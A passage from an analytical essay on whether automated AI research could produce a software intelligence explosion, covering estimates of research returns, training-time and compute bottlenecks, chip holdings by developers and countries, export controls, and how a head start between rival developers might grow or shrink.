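These estimates may be inflated because they come from years when developers were also buying far more computing power. Some new methods help only a little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small run and 4 times in one 100,000 times larger. If a developer discovers the design and then scales up, it will credit its researchers with a gain that came partly from the extra chips. A software-driven explosion would have few extra chips, so gains of this kind would be smaller.

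Davidson thinks the bias is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing power does not grow much in that time. In another invented example, a company's 2026 methods look about 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 methods at the 2026 scale, but only 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale. Correcting for this would lower r by about a quarter, which would take the lowest of the three central estimates from 1.2 to 0.9.

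Progress may also depend on better data, which extra researchers cannot easily supply. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, doubling roughly every 13 months. That is much slower than the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use. The experiment would miss any gains that appear only at larger scale or come from unpublished methods, so the gap does not show that either figure is wrong.

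Automating AI research would not make people write more text, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. But AI can filter existing data, invent new problems and build environments for other models to train in. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. AI research has many such tasks, but biology has fewer because progress there often has to wait for laboratory experiments.

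The true value of r may be higher than most estimates. Most count only gains in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out later training and better tools. They also treat improvements in AI as equivalent to more researchers, although a huge number of mediocre researchers might never do what one exceptional researcher can. As Ho and Whitfill point out, infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. If smarter AI helps research much more than extra copies do, the loop could be stronger than estimated. But if the goal is intelligence rather than efficiency, progress towards it may also have been slower.

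### Work that cannot be divided or handed over

The model has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough of them, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, although experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra research can achieve. In a simple version, with software quality fixed at 1, raising research input from 1 to 10 increases progress by about 80%. Raising it from 10 to a million adds only another 10%. Better software would raise the limit, so automated research could still speed itself up, but the initial jump from thousands of researchers to millions would speed up progress far less than proportionally. This version is harder to estimate from data.

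Tasks that AI cannot do are another obstacle. Charles Jones argues that the parts of a process that have not improved end up setting the pace of the whole, which economists call a weak-link argument. By Amdahl's law, leaving a tenth of the work to people limits the speed-up to ten times. The problem is worse in the growth model, because ideas keep getting harder to find after the speed-up has reached its limit. With λ and β both at 1, a tenfold boost to labour would be fully offset by the time software was ten times better, and progress would be back at its old pace. It would then continue to slow unless people hired more researchers or automated more of the remaining tenth.

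So it matters whether developers automate the remaining tasks faster than the earlier gains wear off. In a 2026 paper that Chan and colleagues summarise, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek found that fast enough automation could produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. Their model covers improvements in both hardware and software, so it is only indirect evidence about software on its own. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest of the research.

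### Training time

Long training runs might slow the loop even if AI did all the research. Ord focuses on the time it takes to go once round the loop, which he calls the generation time. He illustrates its importance with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In this model, AI takes over the research that doubles the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. After four years, computer speed has doubled infinitely many times.

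This works only because the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero. If it could never fall below three months, a developer could complete at most four rounds a year, and software could not reach infinity by any date, however much each round improved it. Ord shows that any mathematical singularity requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time and their gains to add up without limit. He doubts that developers could bring the generation time anywhere near zero.

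But progress can accelerate dramatically without a singularity. If each generation of AI improved its successor by a larger factor than the last, software could improve faster and faster even if every generation took three months. Ord therefore warns against reading too much into a short run of figures. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could continue in the same pattern forever without producing a singularity, even though it might look like the start of one.

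Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can currently take three months or more. If software progress were ten times faster than today, software quality would double about every two weeks. A developer that still needed three months to train each model would then have to make each one about a hundred times better than the last to keep up. Developers could reduce the improvement needed between models by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the run. However, a developer that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner cannot also use it to train a more capable model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these workarounds could help.

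Ord thinks it quite plausible that progress will start at the speed of human research and accelerate as AI takes over more of the loop. Once the generation time has fallen as far as it can, progress would continue at a very fast but steady percentage rate, then later level off. Most of the acceleration would happen while people are still handing research over to AI. Ord also recommends that governments consider requiring developers to report their generation times, which could show how close they are to the steady phase.

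### How far software could improve

Software cannot improve forever on the same chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could rise by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (a million-fold to ten-quadrillion-fold) after full automation. It counts each order of magnitude as one year of recent AI progress, because more computing power and better software have together improved training about tenfold a year. The limit would therefore be 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace of progress.

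That range is one of the assumptions in Forethought's simulations, a judgment about what might be possible rather than a measurement, but it is useful for checking the growth model. When λ is 1.40, progress reaches ten times its current pace after software has improved about 370-fold, far below even the lowest ceiling. When λ is 0.5, the same speedup would require a 15-million-fold improvement. If the true ceiling were a million-fold, software would in that case reach it before the pace had risen tenfold, even though r had been above 1 until then.

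An explosion could also stop well short of any physical limit. Ord lists several possible reasons. Neural networks may be a worse design than some unknown alternative, training data may lack what a system needs to learn certain skills, or the first automated researchers may have weaknesses that they pass on or cannot fix. Even unlimited efficiency might not help with tasks where nobody has a clear way to judge the answers. AI could then become superhuman at mathematics and programming but remain ordinary at other tasks, such as negotiating a treaty that might decide who holds power.

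### The acceleration of 2026

Developers have started to publish evidence about how fast their models are improving. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most methods in modern AI just harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

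According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability that a model assigns to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47% across these models. Small differences in prediction can accompany large differences in what a model can do.

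*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. One might expect a change like this if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. On this account, the fix let OpenAI apply a backlog of human discoveries and use computing power it could not exploit before. An OpenAI executive had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, only that it is the explanation that any alternative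 must improve on.

The figures fit this account fairly well. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already lowered the loss by 0.08 from GPT-3.5. METR's first line falls by only about that much over the whole period to February 2026, which suggests that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the three years after GPT-4. Part of the sevenfold acceleration may therefore come from comparing a good year with several bad ones.

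Loss also doesn't measure much of the progress that developers make after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer made the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) when the company published its own loss curve on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool but says that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. A developer could therefore accelerate sharply with no bend in its loss curve. Human research alone could also bend the curve.

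The same difficulty affects the evidence from Anthropic, where METR tentatively attributed most of an apparent doubling in the pace of progress to AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer, compares the acceleration with an earlier one at OpenAI. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason before answering. Coding agents were not good enough at the time to explain that acceleration. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of reasoning later.

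Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of its four measures. The fourth gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. This is some evidence that a new training method can double the pace on the tasks it suits, without any feedback loop.

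METR had access to interviews and internal data that nostalgebraist did not, so its view of what happened inside Anthropic deserves more weight. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Even if AI caused the doubling, this would not establish that r is above 1. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the evidence strongly supports the first stage but only slightly supports the second, because computing power could still become a bottleneck later. He sees some support for the third, since reinforcement learning made progress easier than expected. Overall, he became much more confident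 that full automation is close, but only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of the third stage instead, since something must have made progress faster. That holds for the past year, but a new training method can produce one large gain and then no more. For the loop to sustain itself, developers would have to keep finding improvements of that size, each time starting from better software and harder problems.

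The loss curve may soon help to distinguish between these explanations. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate since February 2026, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. If OpenAI has mainly been working through a backlog, the curve should start to flatten as the backlog runs out, but it should stay steep or get steeper if AI is increasingly driving the research. OpenAI would also need to publish how much computing power it used for each model, because a larger training run lowers the loss whether people or AI designed it.

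## Computing power as a limit on research and a barrier to rivals

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A developer with a million AI researchers might therefore spend much of its time waiting for results. A shortage of chips would slow the whole field, but some developers more than others, so it could make an intelligence explosion less likely and still leave some followers further behind.

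### How far researchers can replace chips

Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, for how easily one input can take the place of another. Suppose research effort, F, depends equally on experiment compute, K, and research labour, L:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. In the table below, compute stays at 1 and labour increases from 1.

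| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | about 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing chips. If it is below 1, a limited supply of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, however many researchers are added. At 0.9, research effort could still grow several hundredfold before reaching that ceiling, so a compute bottleneck does not rule out a large burst of progress.

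Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put a function of this kind into the growth model from the previous section. They ask when software would improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips, once AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be larger, because only the labour part of research effort grows. If labour's share is one third, r would have to exceed 3.

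If σ is below 1, there is no lasting explosion unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

### One dataset, two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. They reasoned that if chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a firm that can easily swap one for the other should buy a lot more computing power per researcher. The firms did, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which would permit an explosion.

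But firms may need more computing power per researcher simply because their models have grown. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore count experiments close in size to the largest training runs, instead of raw computing power. Computing power got much cheaper over the decade, but training runs grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

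For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each firm used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the firm used for training. That ratio came from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. A fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments a firm could run never changed, but the estimate depends on measuring that number. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

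The first estimate is not very secure either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing power differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They want developers to publish their spending on experiments, by area and over time.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate more directly how much AI improvements raise research productivity. By their rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more chips if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived, and say it is rising. This estimate is based on speed-ups that engineers report, so it may miss delays that would appear only when a huge number of AI researchers competed for the same chips.

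### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers can get more out of their chips by running small experiments and extrapolating from the results. Whitfill and Wu account for this with a factor, x. If a run a thousandth of the frontier size is just as informative as a full one, x is 1,000, and the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

However, a fixed x, no matter how large, does not change their conclusion, because the number of useful experiments would still stop growing. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to change it. If x doubled every time software quality doubled, the number of useful experiments would grow as fast as the number of AI researchers. An explosion would then only require r to be above 1, whatever the value of σ.

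Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and might well find better ways to do it, but warn that researchers may learn little from small runs about what works at increasingly large scales. In particular, small runs could miss methods that help only in very large runs, like those in Davidson's example. In a purely software-driven explosion, though, the largest runs would stop growing, so researchers would at least not have to extrapolate further each year.

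Better researchers also waste fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* with eight AI research tasks. Models and human experts could only design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for at most 40 hours of chip time. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, and each hour of chip time it used was worth 2.3 hours used by the best human expert on each task (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). For the leading models, this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

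A year at the recent rate would be like running the same chips for sixteen times as long. But this may be weak evidence about frontier research, since the tasks gave quick, easily checked feedback and every experiment fitted on one chip. The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' showed no such acceleration, doubling only every 14.6 months. The advantage is also in time, and a model that needs half as long on one chip could not necessarily manage with half of a large cluster, because the order in which it learns things matters.

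Computing power probably doesn't limit research so strictly that better researchers would add nothing. But nobody has shown that better judgment and extrapolation could keep up with millions of AI researchers.

### If chips set the pace

The strict limit still helps show how a shortage of chips would affect developers' relative positions. If research speed depended only on experiment compute, a follower three months behind with as many chips as the leader would move at the same speed and stay three months behind, even if the leader's AI researchers were far better.

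A follower with a tenth of the chips makes about as much progress in a year as the leader makes in five weeks. If it copied everything the leader had on 1 January, it would be almost 11 months of progress behind by the next January. It could copy everything again, but that would not make its own research faster.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a milder case, in which a developer needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. The table compares the two cases for a follower that starts level with the leader.

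| Follower's chips, as a share of the leader's | Progress behind after a year, strict limit | Progress behind after a year, milder case |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 months | 0 months |
| One half | 6 months | 3.5 months |
| One seventh | 10.3 months | 7.5 months |
| One tenth | 10.8 months | 8.2 months |

These figures assume that both sides' stocks of chips stay fixed, which is reasonable for an explosion that lasts months. Over several years, growth in the number of chips matters too. Emberson estimates that growth in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If both sides kept growing at that rate, a follower with a seventh of the leader's chips would have as many as the leader had about 20 months earlier. It could repeat the leader's research with that delay without falling further behind. If growth stopped, the delay would start to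 lengthen.

The actual gap between the United States and China is smaller than this. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), estimates that American developers have a lead of six to nine months and roughly seven times as much computing power as Chinese developers. They may have made up the difference by copying American models or renting chips abroad, or computing power may have mattered less so far than the strict limit implies.

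Even if experiments were not a bottleneck, chips would still matter because AI researchers run on them too. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that an advantage in computing power increasingly translates into speed and manpower as AI improves. But without the bottleneck, more efficient software could make up for having fewer chips. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could run as many researchers if its models were ten times as efficient. If chips strictly limited experiments, the extra researchers would only be waiting to run experiments on the same few chips.

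### Who has the chips

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip made by the American company Nvidia. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025, which cover computing power used for research, training and running models for customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Compared with OpenAI |
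|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 91% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 57% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 35% |

All five developers have computing power within a factor of three of each other. Anthropic had about two thirds as much as OpenAI, yet its model scored highest in Jaffe and Sherburn's test. So a moderate shortage of chips does not seem to prevent a developer from leading.

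The ranking of companies by computing power can also change quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent one entire data center and a portion of another from xAI, now part of SpaceX. The first alone holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, a quarter of what Anthropic was using in December.

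The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they could still grow faster than the chip industry, but not for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the total and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's tripled, they would have about four fifths within five years. After that, any developer that wanted to grow much faster than chip production would have to take capacity from someone else.

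The gap between countries is much larger than the gaps between these five. According to an Epoch AI analysis of customs records, reported in 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the United States acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing power from 2022 onwards, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 10%, though its share of the number of chips is higher, at 18%, because it relies more on weaker ones. Parrack puts the American advantage at nine to one.

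Such ratios can mislead, because no single American developer has all the country's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's central estimates, that is more than any of the five American developers was using at the end of 2025. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips when the United States could not. If it had done so, a single Chinese project could have had enough computing power to compete with OpenAI, but Chinese companies would have had to give up almost everything else they do with AI.

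That option may soon disappear because American companies are spending far more. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, compared with $53 billion over three years at Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies. By October, the four companies' plans totaled as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune. Epoch AI expects the industry's total to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. It doubts that spending could keep doubling after that unless AI greatly sped up economic growth.

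New capacity is already growing more slowly than the total. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that continues, growth in total capacity should slow towards the same rate, and a follower with a seventh of the leader's chips would be about 25 months behind in hardware instead of 20.

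### Landlords, governments and chipmakers

AI developers often do not own the chips they use. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the computing power they use. Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceX, which are both building rival models.

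This gives the owners some power over which developers can grow, but they could not easily stop an explosion that had already started. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents mostly through long-term contracts. If software on existing chips drove a year of rapid progress, those contracts might well last longer than the year. The owners would have more influence if a government ordered them to intervene or if the developer needed more chips.

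The American government already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, but smugglers have evaded these controls on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. Some of the evidence comes from trade records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

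Chinese companies can also rent chips from foreign cloud providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be accessing between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end would add about a quarter to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total, and the high end would more than quadruple it. The government that regulates a cloud provider could cut off access to rented chips at short notice, which it could not do with smuggled chips.

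In November 2026, Washington and American developers moved against the smuggling and overseas rental of chips and the copying of American models (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Wang had already estimated a lead of up to nine months, so the measures may preserve the gap more than widen it. They also make Chinese developers more dependent on Huawei, the country's main maker of AI chips.

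The policy might not last, either. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, contrasts strict enforcement with a transactional approach, in which the controls are open to negotiation with China. Rhodium thinks a middle path is more likely than either. Sellers will keep pushing for looser rules, because the Chinese market has been "massively lucrative" for Nvidia, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026). *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends closing the gaps in chip controls, tracking sales of American chips, and tightening controls on chipmaking machines.

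A country that cannot buy chips needs chipmaking machines to produce its own. The chip supply chain runs through several countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that these countries' influence depends on what drives AI progress. If better software is enough, power goes to whoever already has chips and the best algorithms, but if progress also requires better chips, the leader needs the companies that design and make them.

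If progress needs many more chips, it also depends on mining, construction and energy, where China and the Gulf states are strong. Davidson and colleagues expect power to be most widely spread in this case, because many countries and companies would be involved. New chip factories would also take years to build, so other countries would have more time to react than if the leader needed only new software.

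### Whom a compute limit protects

A compute limit would protect large followers from a leader that is ahead mainly in software. Google DeepMind, for example, has about as many chips as OpenAI, and its parent company owns far more. If OpenAI automated its research three months before DeepMind, a tight limit would keep that lead from growing much. Cloud companies and chipmakers would also keep their influence, since the leader could not speed up much without them.

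The same limit would shut out startups, universities and most countries. They could copy a finished model but not run enough experiments to develop the next one at the leader's pace. China is in between, with enough chips for one or two very large projects but not for an industry like the American one. Its position depends on Huawei, smuggling and US government decisions.

A compute limit makes one company less likely to pull away from all the others, and makes American companies as a group more likely to stay ahead. It also means that some of the important choices come in the years before a rival automates its research, when a follower can still buy, rent or manufacture the chips it will need.

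## How a head start could grow

A follower with fewer chips falls behind because its research moves more slowly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a leader could also pull away from an equally well-equipped rival if AI progress speeds up sharply. He used "takeoff" to mean the rise from human-level AI to far more capable AI. Whether the leader pulls away depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the lag between projects.

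If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate. At speeds in between, either could happen. To estimate typical lags, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build. The second country was about one month behind in crewed spaceflight, four years behind with the atomic bomb, and five years behind with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads.

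A lag can matter even when two projects' takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, each takeoff lasts a year, and the leader starts six months before the follower. Progress is slower for the first nine months, while people still do most of the work of improving the AI. The AI then does most of that work and reaches strong superintelligence in another three months. At that point, the follower's progress is still three months away from speeding up.

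The follower in this example is still six months behind the leader when it finishes. Bostrom thought the leader could use those six months to disable its rivals and make its control permanent, so his argument does not require the lag to grow. It depends on how large the gap in capability becomes during that time and on what the leader does with it.

### Months and multiples

If AI capability grows tenfold a year, a developer with a three-month lead has AI about 1.8 times as capable as its rival's (10^0.25). If both developers' progress speeds up and they stay three months apart, that gap grows very quickly.

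| Pace of progress, compared with tenfold a year | Time lead | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| Twice as fast | 3 months | 3.2-fold |
| Five times as fast | 3 months | 18-fold |
| Ten times as fast | 3 months | 316-fold |

It is hard to say what a 316-fold gap would mean in practice. AI has recently improved roughly tenfold a year, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that each thousandfold improvement has brought a jump about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A 316-fold gap is a little less than one such jump, and would be obvious to anyone who used both systems. A 1.8-fold gap is about a twelfth of a jump, and might be hard to notice.

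The table assumes a steady pace. For progress that keeps accelerating, a simple formula is

capability = 1 ÷ (T − t),

where t is the time in months and T is the month in which capability would become infinite. Let T be 12 for the leader and 15 for the follower.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.25-fold | 3 months |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1.5-fold | 3 months |
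| 9 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2-fold | 3 months |
| 11 | 1 | 0.25 | 4-fold | 3 months |
| 11.5 | 2 | 0.29 | 7-fold | 3 months |

The follower reaches level 1 in month 14, three months after the leader. It reaches every other level three months after the leader too, because both developers follow the same path and the follower started later.

Real software would hit some ceiling before it became infinitely good. If the ceiling is 1, the leader reaches it in month 11 and stops improving. Its advantage then falls from fourfold to threefold in month 12 and twofold in month 13, and disappears in month 14. If the ceiling is 10, the leader reaches it just before month 12 and is briefly 31 times as capable as the follower, but the follower still reaches it three months later. The leader would be at least ten times as capable for only about ten weeks.

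Acceleration alone therefore gives the leader a temporary advantage. A higher ceiling makes that advantage larger but barely prolongs it. The time lead grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress, for example because it has fewer chips.

### An argument its author withdrew

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could become dominant even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He granted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with many projects advancing together. He still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

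Kokotajlo started from military history, where the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had steamships with iron hulls. He was fairly confident that, several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. If history ran 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should be worth as much as those 30 years, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months should be enough. A company could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything that others published. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point, living on money from investors or governments.

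Countries had tried to keep technology to themselves before and failed. Britain passed laws to stop its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. Kokotajlo thought that a company would leak less than a whole economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. He also thought that the followers would find it harder to share research in a coalition against the leader than to organize a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

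Some of his arithmetic overstates the leader's advantage. In his scenario, that advantage shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and the low end of that range is far short of the 30 years he thought a conqueror would need.

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival picks up 100 new ideas a year, so it is three years behind. If the rival starts to pick up 1,000 a year, it will need less than four months to get the same 300 ideas.

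He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind.

So assuming a constant time lead, as the tables above do, already favours the leader. The lead stays constant if each developer depends on its own discoveries. The more they both depend on shared ones, the faster the lead shrinks as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo concluded that his published argument was wrong, but still guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to dominate. He also thought that leaks and spying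 would speed up less than research, which would help the leader, but he was unsure whether that would be enough.

### Amodei's case for a durable lead

Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* applies the idea to countries. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that if China could not get that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time; otherwise China would have them too. He thought it unclear whether an exclusive lead would last, but possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

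Amodei's reason is that AI can help make smarter AI. That feedback loop alone would speed up progress without lengthening the American lead, so China would still arrive the same number of months later. But Amodei is describing a China that cannot get the chips, which would slow its research as well as delay it. The chip shortage supports his claim much better than the feedback loop does, but it also means the lead would last only as long as the shortage. Amodei has an interest in export controls because they hold back some of his company's competitors, though he denies that they are a way to avoid competition.

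The line between Amodei's two worlds is less clear than he expected. ChinaTalk estimates that China as a whole has passed the threshold of millions of chips, but those chips are divided among many companies. Amodei also doubted that countries with equal AI would be equally powerful, because he thought China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses and might take a commanding lead that way.

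Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. A commentator at the Lowy Institute replies that China is behind the United States, but not by years. Dan Wang's more recent estimate of the American lead supports this reply, and Epoch AI finds that the best models anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

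If progress were fast enough, even a short lead could be sufficient for lock-in, provided the leader could act on it before losing it. Otherwise the leader would need to lengthen it.

### Keeping the best models in-house

When a developer sells its best model, competitors who are trying to catch up can use it too. Suppose AI has doubled the speed of research at two companies, and the follower is three months behind. The leader then builds a model that makes research five times as fast as it was before AI. If the leader sells the model immediately, the follower can use it to reach the leader's current level in 1.2 months instead of three. If the leader keeps the model to itself, the follower takes three months to build an equivalent and stays three months behind from then on.

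In this example, secrecy keeps the time lead from shrinking but does not lengthen it. Secrecy would lengthen the lead only if the follower took longer than the leader did to build an equivalent model, or could not build one at all.

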